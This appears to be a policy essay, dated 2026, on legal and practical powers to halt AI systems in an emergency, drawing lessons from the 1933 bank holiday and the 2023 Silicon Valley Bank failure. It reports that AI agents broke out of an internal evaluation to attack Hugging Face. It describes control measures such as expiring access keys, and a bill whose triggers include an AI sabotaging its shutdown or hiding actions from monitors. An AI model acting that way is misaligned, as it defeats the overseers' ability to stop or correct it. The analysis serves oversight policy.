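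As with the guarantee of money market funds, officials had turned to an old law that seemed close enough. But this time the measure hurt the company it applied to and many of its customers, and one of them sued on June 23. Companies may comply with a doubtful order for a few hours while their lawyers read it, but they are less likely to comply for months.

The letter would also have been a poor tool for an emergency inside a company. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but they do not clearly let officials stop an American company's American staff from running a model on its own computers, which is where OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. An order barring foreign employees could even remove some of the engineers who know how to fix the problem.

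The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government contracts that he considers necessary for national defense and to put them ahead of other work. In an AI emergency, he might use it to give defenders computing power at a cloud company, or to speed up production of replacement equipment for a damaged power grid. The law also lets the government demand information from industry, and the Biden administration relied on it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on the largest AI training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

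Ordering a company to stop is harder to justify under this law. Government lawyers could point to the president's power to allocate materials, services and facilities, and argue that it lets him take computing capacity away from a dangerous model. No court has ruled on that argument. According to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), Trump said in September that existing laws, including this one, could deal with AI threats, while experts warned that nobody had tested them on the most advanced models. The law was due to expire in December 2026.

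The Defense Production Act has spread far from its original purpose, which is a problem even for its supporters. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. This wide definition would make the act more useful in an AI emergency, but also easier to abuse in ordinary times.

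The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings with foreign people and companies. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, so the act is better suited to a foreign group that has stolen a model than to an American company that has lost control of one. It has an exception for "informational materials", which might cover a model's answers. Harvard Law Review describes the act as an even weaker basis than export controls for cutting off access to Fable, although the Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia.

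Ten days before the Fable letter, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which directly addresses advanced AI. Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to qualify. The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license for new models. If a developer agrees to share a model, officials have a chance to spot a danger early, but the order gives them no new power to act on it.

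It also leaves existing powers in place, so a government with a voluntary system could still impose a ban the same month. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways the system could miss a dangerous model: a large developer might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. On September 29, six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House promising internal controls and outside audits, but the accord was also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

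Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House group coordinating AI policy, has since said that officials would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate", according to Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. In mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Because officials mention this power in negotiations but have not defined it, companies have a reason to keep officials happy, and doing so does not necessarily make their models safe.

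U.S. officials therefore have a fast procedure with a doubtful legal basis, a law for directing production that may expire, and a voluntary preview of new models. None of these clearly lets them order an American developer to shut down a system it is running in the United States. A bipartisan bill would give the Department of Homeland Security that power, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

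### Promises that companies make to themselves

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have written some of the missing triggers themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to testing for them and adding particular safeguards if a model has them. This is a private form of pre-authorization. A company that has decided in advance which test results require it to stop does not have to argue about it when a launch is scheduled and a competitor is ahead.

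The company can also change its mind. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the public may get the same dangerous models a few months later from less careful developers. But a promise to pause is useful only when a company would otherwise be reluctant to pause, and close competition creates that reluctance. The revised policy relaxes the commitment in the situation where outsiders would most want it kept. Central banks are also tempted to break their promises when the time comes, but they are usually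 bound by laws that their governors cannot rewrite.

California's SB 53 makes these policies slightly more binding by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers may still revise the framework if they publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The state can therefore penalize a company for violating its framework, but not for weakening it through a published revision.

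Voluntary action can still be faster than anything the law provides. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack without any government order. But it did so 12 days after the attack ended, and a company that disagreed about the danger could have kept training and using the model.

### China's four phases

China has done more to fit AI into a general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. Officials already use this sequence for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied it to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies to automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

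People who handle other disasters already know the sequence, so nobody has to invent one during an AI emergency. China also has a legal checkpoint that the United States lacks. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

It is less certain how much this would help in a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues find that the current measures mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Checking a model for political content gives officials little information about whether it could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. They recommend that regulators require companies to test for these dangers and adopt frontier safety policies, which would fill in the first two phases of the framework.

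Some groups in China have started doing this voluntarily. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models before release and fix security problems promptly. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can halt further development or release.

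These commitments have the same weakness as American ones, because a company can interpret its own red line in its favor. They also do little for the response to an emergency. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires, and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Neither TC260's guidelines nor a company's safety policy can supply the engineers who would have to trace a running agent and cut off its access at any hour, and a government can only find out whether it has such engineers by attempting the work.

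## The Silicon Valley Bank weekend of March 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, American officials already had the discount window, a law for dangerous bank failures and an agency that routinely closes banks. They still had to improvise a response in about two days.

A decision window is a period when harm has stopped or is moving slowly enough for officials to choose a response. In finance it is often a weekend, because frightened depositors cannot move large sums until Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments, reopens for Monday's business.

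### From Wednesday to Sunday

SVB was the 16th-largest bank in the United States, and its customers were mostly start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. They deposited large sums in 2020 and 2021, and SVB put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the ones SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, a loss nearly equal to its $15.5 billion in capital. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, reports that over 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured.

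On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would raise about $2 billion from investors. The announcement drew attention to the losses on the bonds the bank still held.

On Thursday, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, according to California's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI, 2023). That was a quarter of SVB's deposits. SVB first sought a loan from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, a government-sponsored lender that raises money by selling debt and so can usually lend only while markets are open. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* reports that SVB asked around midday in California, too late for a loan of the size it wanted. SVB turned down a smaller loan and instead asked the lender to send $20 billion of collateral to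 the Fed's discount window. SVB could not get the collateral there in time and ended the day with a cash balance of about minus $958 million.

On Friday morning, customers asked for another $100 billion. The two days' requests came to about 85 percent of SVB's deposits. Regulators normally close a bank on a Friday evening, but SVB could not survive another business day, so the DFPI closed it before 9 a.m. and handed it to the FDIC. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a new bank and told uninsured depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a claim on the rest.

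Closing SVB stopped the run there, but depositors were also leaving other banks, which stayed open on Friday. Some of those banks began borrowing at the discount window that day, according to Fortune's *Fed mulls easing banks' access to its discount window following SVB collapse* (2023).

The best official account of the weekend is *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reports that staff at the Fed and the FDIC called banks to find out who was withdrawing and how much cash was left. Companies were already preparing large withdrawals from other banks. Treasury staff talked to asset managers and a venture capital trade group, and checked banks' financial accounts from the end of December. The FDIC also looked for a buyer for SVB but did not find one it could accept.

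On Sunday evening, before markets opened in Asia, the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that the FDIC would protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that the state had closed that day. The Fed would also open a new lending program for other banks.

### The exception and the new program

The FDIC normally has to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. Since 1991, the law has also barred it from protecting uninsured depositors if doing so would add to the fund's losses. The systemic risk exception lifts these limits, but only if several people agree:

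- at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Fed's board must recommend it in writing;
- the Treasury secretary must then determine that following the usual rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed help would reduce the harm;
- the secretary must consult the president before deciding.

Both boards voted unanimously. The FDIC must recover any extra loss by charging other banks, and GAO must review each use of the exception.

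In October 2008 the FDIC used the systemic risk exception to guarantee certain accounts at banks across the country, but in 2010 Congress limited it to banks that have already failed. Officials in 2023 could therefore promise full protection to depositors at SVB and Signature, but not to companies whose banks were still open.

The Bank Term Funding Program was meant to help those other banks. If a bank owned a bond with a face value of $100 that would sell for $85, the discount window would normally lend a little less than $85 against it. The new program lent the full $100 for up to a year, so the bank could pay departing depositors without selling the bond at a loss. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) notes that the discount window would also start valuing this collateral at face value.

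The program departed from Bagehot's advice because the loans could exceed the market value of the collateral and the interest rate was only slightly above market rates. The Fed created it under Section 13(3), and the Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover losses. That money came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, the currency fund the Treasury had used to guarantee money market funds in 2008. Banks had borrowed about $74 billion by April 19, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*.

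GAO thinks the FDIC's actions probably helped prevent more instability, but it found no way to separate the effects of the two measures because they were introduced together. The evidence for a quick recovery is mixed. The cost of insuring against default by similar regional banks kept rising until the end of March, and smaller banks lost deposits for two weeks. First Republic, a large San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, lost more than $100 billion of deposits that quarter, and regulators closed it on May 1.

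### Why the existing tools were not enough

The Fed published its own review of SVB on April 28. The review is unusually critical of the Fed's supervisors, but the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that staff wrote it in about six weeks and did not cover anything after March 8. The review therefore explains well why SVB was unprepared but is little help in judging whether officials made good choices that weekend.

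SVB had good bonds to offer the Fed's discount window, which had existed for more than a century, but it had pledged little collateral there and had never made a test transaction. It also had not signed up for another standing Fed facility that lends cash overnight against bonds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, SVB could not quickly move its bonds to the Fed from the firms that held them.

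Other banks had the same weakness. A Reuters report, republished by Cyprus Mail as *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed in an emergency* (2023), quotes Huberto Ennis, an economist at the Richmond Fed, who judged that a meaningful share of banks had lacked ready access to the discount window. The Fed publishes its discount window loans only after two years, so he could not tell how many banks had prepared since. Reuters also asked large banks with no public record of borrowing from the window whether they had tested their access, and one had last done so before 2010.

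Quicker access to funds would probably not have saved SVB. The $20 billion it tried to move on Thursday would have covered its overdraft, but customers wanted to withdraw $100 billion on Friday morning. The Fed's reviewers concluded that better preparation might only have slowed the failure. Even a delay until Friday evening would have helped, because officials would have had a chance to plan the closure before announcing it.

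Supervisors had foreseen much of this. In November 2021, they issued six findings on how SVB managed its cash and told the bank that its plan for raising emergency cash relied on unrealistic assumptions and that it had not tested its funding sources enough. At the end of August 2022, SVB's own stress test showed that it would be about $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October, its managers changed some of the test's assumptions, which reduced the cash the bank appeared to need by roughly $13 billion without raising any money. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it in 2023.

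SVB ended 2022 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). In an internal memo that December, supervisors at the San Francisco Fed (2022) noted the bank's large unrealized bond losses and its reliance on short-term borrowing. They spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it (Fed review, quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*).

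Supervisors had recognized the danger at SVB but not acted on it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* called their approach "too deliberative" because staff kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus. It also blamed a change in policy after 2018, when the Fed applied lighter rules to banks of SVB's size and put more of the burden of proof on supervisors. If supervisors had made SVB pledge collateral and test the discount window in 2021, the bank would not have faced a crisis in a single afternoon.

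SVB's stress test had also assumed that many depositors would take more than 30 days to leave, but customers asked for most of their money in less than 24 hours. A bank could have honestly passed a 30-day test and still failed on the second day of a run this fast.

### How unusual was the speed?

Regulators offered three explanations for the speed of the run: technology that makes withdrawals easier, social media, and large uninsured deposits among customers who knew one another. The most detailed evidence comes from payment records. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) compares the money flowing out of each bank each day with that bank's normal pattern, and identifies runs at 22 banks, only two of which failed that month. A small number of large depositors caused the runs and moved much of their money to the biggest banks. The banks that survived replaced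 the lost money by borrowing from Federal Home Loan Banks and the discount window.

The runs took place on only two days, Friday the 10th and Monday the 13th, and stopped on Tuesday, according to a 2024 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. Monday's withdrawals came after Sunday's announcement. Depositors may have needed a day to see that it was working, or the new lending may have mattered more than the promise.

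Tweets using SVB's stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on March 9, some two and a half hours before tweets using the bank's name, according to *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023). This suggests that investors raised the alarm before the wider public did. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared banks by how much attention Twitter users had paid them before the run. The third of banks that had received the most attention lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks, and bond losses and uninsured deposits did not explain the difference.

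Social media probably spread the fear, but a fall in share prices is different from a run on deposits. Banks that people discuss on Twitter may also have customers who are better connected in other ways. Several venture capital firms advised the companies they had funded to leave SVB, and a few emails like that could have led customers to empty hundreds of accounts without a single tweet.

In *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), the Fed historian Jonathan Rose compares the 2023 runs with those of 1984 and 2008. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, lost about 30 percent of its deposits in ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost about 10 percent in a little over two weeks in 2008. SVB lost a quarter in one day, which was unusually fast by any historical standard. But Rose points out that big companies have been able to withdraw money electronically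 since the late 1970s, and that they also led the earlier runs on the largest banks. Phones and banking apps mostly sped up withdrawals by households and small businesses.

The type of customer may therefore matter more than the technology. SVB's ten largest depositors held more than $13 billion in total, and many of its other customers shared investors and worked in the same industry. *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (Kelly and Rose, 2025) describes the crisis as a reaction to banks that had built their business around venture capital and cryptocurrency firms. Long before a run, a supervisor can find out how many depositors would have to decide to withdraw to cause one, and whether they talk to each other. Supervisors should use this information to estimate how much time they would have to act.

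### The promise to uninsured depositors

The most serious criticism of the rescue is that it contradicted the government's earlier positions. On Friday the FDIC applied its insurance limit to SVB's depositors, and two days later it protected accounts of any size. The Fed had exempted SVB from its strictest rules because it considered banks of that size less dangerous to the financial system, but then voted that SVB's failure threatened that system.

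At a Senate hearing on March 16, James Lankford of Oklahoma asked Janet Yellen, by then Treasury secretary, whether the government would also protect all depositors at every small bank in his state. She answered that it would do so only if she and the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve decided that the danger was systemic. Lankford objected that this gave large depositors a reason to move their money from small banks to big ones. He had a point, because a company that wanted safety could now reasonably choose a bank whose failure officials would see as a systemic danger.

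GAO reviewed 18 studies and interviewed four academics, and found general agreement that protecting all deposits can increase moral hazard, partly because depositors have less reason to check on their banks. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion in losses that uninsured depositors at the two banks would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures*. That is about 10 percent of their uninsured deposits. Most companies could have survived a loss of that size, and the FDIC could have paid them, say, 80 percent on Monday and the rest as it sold the banks' assets.

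Officials did not know the size of the losses that weekend. They worried that companies without access to their cash would miss payrolls, and that even a small loss would set off runs at other banks with many uninsured deposits. The government did not protect SVB's shareholders and bondholders. The decision to protect all deposits was defensible, but hard to reconcile with the published insurance limit. If Congress had set a higher limit for business payment accounts, an option the FDIC favored in a report that May, it would have made the choice openly instead of leaving it to officials on a Sunday.

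### What could create a decision window for AI

Software keeps running over the weekend, when a company has the fewest people at work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a Saturday to a Monday. Even in finance, the weekend pause is getting shorter. The Fed's instant payment service, FedNow, has run around the clock since July 2023, although it limits the size of each payment.

Weekends work as decision windows because depositors depend on a payment system that officials control. AI systems also depend on things people control, including computing power, access keys and network connections. The owners of these resources could create a similar window by setting access to end or slow down unless someone decides otherwise.

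A developer could, for example, give an agent access keys that expire every few hours unless a person renews them. If the agent started doing harm on a Saturday and nobody noticed, it would still lose its access. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts has a similar purpose, but it applies only after an alert. Renewing the keys would be a nuisance, and tired staff might do it without checking. Expiring keys also wouldn't stop an agent that had stolen somebody else's keys.

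Companies could also delay actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting backups or making large payments. The terms of many American savings accounts already let the bank demand seven days' notice before a withdrawal. Banks almost never do this, because customers would take it as a sign that the bank was in trouble. A routine delay gives no such signal, so an AI company would do better to apply delays every day than to save them for emergencies. But a delay on installing new software, for instance, would also hold up urgent security fixes, and an exemption for those fixes would be an obvious target for attackers.

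Neither measure would help once a dangerous model was running on an attacker's own computers. Officials would then have to rely on the victims for time to respond. If a hospital or power company can disconnect its systems and work by hand for three days, officials have about three days to find an answer, however fast the attacker's software is.

On SVB's last afternoon, customers could withdraw money in seconds, but moving the collateral took hours. AI companies and their customers could check for the same mismatch before an emergency by comparing how long it takes to cut off an agent with how quickly the agent could do serious damage. They would also need to know who has the authority to act in the time they gain. In March 2023, officials knew from the start whose votes they needed, but the United States has no comparable rule for deciding to stop an AI system.

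## Ordering a stop: the 1933 bank holiday and shutdown powers for AI

In March 1933 the United States government temporarily closed every bank in the country, both sound and failing. This bank holiday was a system-wide pause, in which the government stops every firm of one type, whether or not it suspects any particular one. In a targeted shutdown, the government stops one firm or product because of something it has done or seems about to do, as California did when it closed SVB. In a voluntary pause, a company stops itself and decides when to start again.

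A system-wide pause is most useful when officials know that something is wrong but cannot tell where. They don't need evidence against any single firm, and no firm has to admit that it is in trouble. However, the pause also stops sound firms and everyone who relies on them. An emergency shutdown order, meaning a binding government order to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system, could be targeted or system-wide, but the main American proposals of 2026 are targeted.

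### How one state's closure spread the panic

Thousands of American banks failed in the three years before 1933. On February 14, 1933, the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to keep one large Detroit bank from failing, after its biggest depositor, Henry Ford, could not agree with the Treasury on a rescue. According to *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009), the closure set off the panic that the governor had wanted to prevent. People elsewhere took it as proof that banks were unsafe and hurried to withdraw their money. Currency in circulation rose from $5.47 billion on February 8 to $7.25 billion on March 8.

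The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly ruled out a bank holiday. Indiana instead let banks limit withdrawals to 0.1 percent of a deposit, which avoided the word "holiday". Maryland's governor gave in and declared a holiday on February 24, and by March 4 every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals.

New York's leading bankers had resisted a closure there. Jabaily reports in *Bank Holiday of 1933* that they told the governor they "would rather stay open and take their beating", because closing would hurt their prestige. They changed their minds on March 3, as the New York Fed ran short of the gold that the law required it to hold against its notes. Even then, they wanted the record to show that they had not asked for the holiday. A bank that closes alone looks weak, so each preferred to wait for an order that covered every bank.

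### A wartime law and a nine-hour act

Officials at the Treasury and the Fed had already drafted a national order for President Herbert Hoover. It relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that gave the president some control over gold and foreign exchange. According to Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism*, Hoover doubted that the order would survive a court challenge. In his last weeks in office, he was also unwilling to act without the public support of his successor, Franklin Roosevelt.

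Roosevelt took office on March 4 and signed an order based on those drafts a day and a half later, at 1 a.m. on Monday, March 6. In *Proclamation 2039* (1933), Roosevelt blamed hoarding and foreign speculation and promised "a period of respite". Banks could not pay out deposits, make loans or transfer money abroad through Thursday.

On Thursday, March 9, Congress received the Emergency Banking Act, passed it and sent it to Roosevelt within nine hours. The act approved what he had already done, and *Proclamation 2040* (1933), which extended the closure the same day, cited that approval. The holiday had therefore rested on a doubtful reading of an old law for only three days. The act also let officials take control of weak banks, let the government invest in banks that needed capital, and let the Fed issue emergency notes against ordinary bank assets instead of gold.

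Daily life went on surprisingly well during the bank holiday. Stores gave credit, and railroads promised not to leave travelers stranded. In the Bronx traffic court, 28 people spent a day in jail rather than pay fines of $2 to $5 in cash. Jabaily found little panic, though nobody knew when the banks would reopen.

### Sorting the banks

Officials divided the banks into three classes. Class A banks were sound and could reopen. Class B banks might reopen after reorganizing or finding new capital, and Class C banks were insolvent and would stay closed. On Sunday, March 12, Roosevelt explained the plan over the radio and told listeners it was "safer to keep your money in a reopened bank than under the mattress".

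Licensed banks reopened on Monday in the 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, on Tuesday in about 250 other cities with a check clearinghouse, and from Wednesday everywhere else. Depositors lined up to put money in. By the end of March they had returned about $1.18 billion, two-thirds of the increase in the public's cash holdings since early February.

In *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023) give the most detailed count of the reopenings, tracing individual banks through the holiday in Fed records and a commercial directory. Of 16,790 commercial banks in business on March 6, 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of the month, nearly 85 percent of them within the first week. Just under 4,000 closed for good or had to find substantial new capital before reopening. Some states also allowed partial reopening. Massachusetts banks at first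 let customers withdraw only $10, for food, fuel and medicine.

The inspection behind these decisions was less thorough than Roosevelt's listeners probably imagined. Francis Awalt, who oversaw the national banks, did not ask his examiners to start sorting them until March 8, and the examiners relied on recent reports because they had no time for new ones. He first thought that about 2,500 national banks had enough cash to reopen. Once the new act let banks borrow more freely, he raised the figure to about 5,300. He also wanted every community to have some banking service, which was a good reason to open a bank but was not evidence that the bank was sound. Jesse Jones, who ran the government agency that invested in banks, later wrote that a great many unsound banks had reopened.

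### Why the cash came back

Silber credits the emergency notes, rather than the inspection, with ending the panic. Only "the financially naive", he writes, could have thought that the government had examined thousands of banks in a week. The notes allowed the Fed to supply a reopened bank with as much currency as its depositors might demand. The regional Reserve Banks feared losing money on such loans, so on March 11 Roosevelt promised by telegram to ask Congress to cover their losses. The New York Fed's directors had already recorded in their minutes that the Reserve Banks were becoming guarantors of the reopened banks' deposits. Silber calls the result 100 percent deposit insurance in practice, ten months before the FDIC's limited insurance began.

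Dighe objects that many depositors may well have been naive, and that even *The Wall Street Journal* did not question the review. He also argues that people feared their banks were insolvent, and that new notes would not have eased that fear. Others credit the measures against gold hoarding, including a Fed threat to publish hoarders' names, which would fit Wigmore's view that the run was on gold.

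All of this happened within about a week, so the date the cash returned cannot settle the argument. Comparing banks that reopened at different times is more useful. The Fed stood behind all of them, so if only the guarantee had mattered, depositors would have had no reason to prefer a bank that reopened on Monday to one that reopened three weeks later. But Jaremski and colleagues found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened even a few days or weeks later. The difference lasted for a decade, although Roosevelt had told his listeners that a later date meant nothing.

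Depositors therefore treated the order of reopening as a sign of each bank's health, and sometimes it was. Harriman National Bank in New York looked strong enough on paper to reopen early, but regulators kept it closed, and in 1934 a court convicted its president of fraud. Regulators may also have known of problems at other late-reopening banks that the published accounts did not show, so stigma may explain less of the gap than it appears to. The study also found that the shift of deposits had no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered.

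The comparison shows that inspection had some influence, but not that it would have been enough without the guarantee, because the Fed backed every reopened bank.

### What the holiday depended on

In 1933 the government could close every bank because each one had a charter, a supervisor and a street address where police could be posted. When Michigan closed its banks, people rushed to withdraw money from banks in other states, but the national closure left no banks open. The closure did not bring back the cash that people had already taken home, and the panic ended only because they chose to deposit it again.

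The closure was also short, and by March 15 banks with 90 percent of the country's banking resources had reopened. Shopkeepers could give credit for a week, but few could have done so for three months.

People had reason to trust the banks that reopened. Examiners had inspected them, and if the examiners licensed a bad bank by mistake, the guarantee would still pay its depositors.

A government could stop the leading AI developers with a few phone calls, which is easier than closing 17,000 banks. Restarting them would be harder, because if inspectors cleared a model that was still dangerous, printing money would not undo the harm. An AI pause might therefore need much better inspection than the bank holiday did, though much less money.

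### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a programming interface or as a hosted service. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test, read literally, could leave out the newest models, which earned nothing last year and which officials know least about. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could close that gap.

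Companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

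If the Homeland Security secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, he could, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order the company to take "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify its compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

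The bill would give officials a much clearer legal basis than the export-control letter that took Fable 5 offline in June, but its fines would be a weak deterrent for the largest AI companies. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Anthropic's reported annualized revenue at the end of July was $65 billion, or about $178 million a day, so a company of that size would lose far less by paying the fine than by switching everything off. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which would probably be the more effective threat.

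The bill covers four kinds of incident:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

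Only the second item on the list requires harm, so the department could act early. But the other three have no minimum severity, and a company running millions of agent tasks might have a minor case of concealment every day. The list fits misuse by people less well, because a model that helps a customer make a pathogen is pursuing the customer's goal. It is unclear whether the department could act in that case before anyone died.

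### An exclusion for tests

An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers try to provoke bad behavior, and a company that had to report it every time they succeeded might test less.

The bill could also fail to cover the Hugging Face breach, the event that made it timely. OpenAI said publicly that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", in a statement quoted by Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that one of the models involved was also unreleased, while the bill deals with systems offered to third parties.

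The version on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters were probably not thinking of a test that escaped. The government could still argue that the exclusion for tests no longer applies after an escape, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. But a company's lawyers could rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle the matter by excluding tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

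Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object to kill-switch proposals in general because it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the official who decides but is weaker on the other two points. It is vague about what "shut down" covers, so a company might stop serving customers but go on training the model or using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal use. The bill also doesn't provide for anything like a bank holiday, because each order goes to the company "at issue" in an incident. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a separate bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily. That is closer to a system-wide pause, but it would stop companies from building new systems, not necessarily from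 running existing ones.

As of November 26, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted to pass it before the session ended on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### California's report

On November 18, California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report of recommendations prepared with advice from four outside experts. The state would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would have to develop verified shutdown procedures (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This cap is the part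 of the report that most resembles a system-wide pause, because it could apply to the whole industry.

CalMatters reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Making it a last resort protects companies that are already dealing with the problem. But in July, OpenAI had not yet recognized that its own agents were responsible, so it had not refused to act and the condition for a shutdown order would not have been met.

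The report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. SB 53 already requires developers to report within 24 hours when they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline would make a shutdown order more useful, because an event as short as the Hugging Face attack would probably be over before an order that followed a 15-day report.

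None of this is law yet. State legislators could introduce bills when they returned on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Congress could still limit what states do through the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, and Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum.

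A single state faces a milder version of Michigan's problem. If California switched off one company's model, customers of other AI companies would have no reason to panic. The first company's customers would move to those competitors, which is harmless if only that model is faulty, but not if the competitors' models have the same weakness and the state has no authority over them.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

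Both proposals would largely leave out open-weight models. H.R. 9917 would let the department consider how a developer makes its weights available when the department updates the definitions, but the bill's duties fall on companies that run a system for others. A large cloud company that hosted an open-weight model might meet the thresholds, but thousands of small hosts would not. The bill also exempts anyone who runs a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

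Removing that exemption would achieve little, because nobody knows who holds the copies. In 1933 the government had a similar problem with the cash in people's homes, but it got most of the money back because depositors gained from returning it and the gold hoarders among them feared publicity. Someone with a useful model on his own computer has neither reason to give it up.

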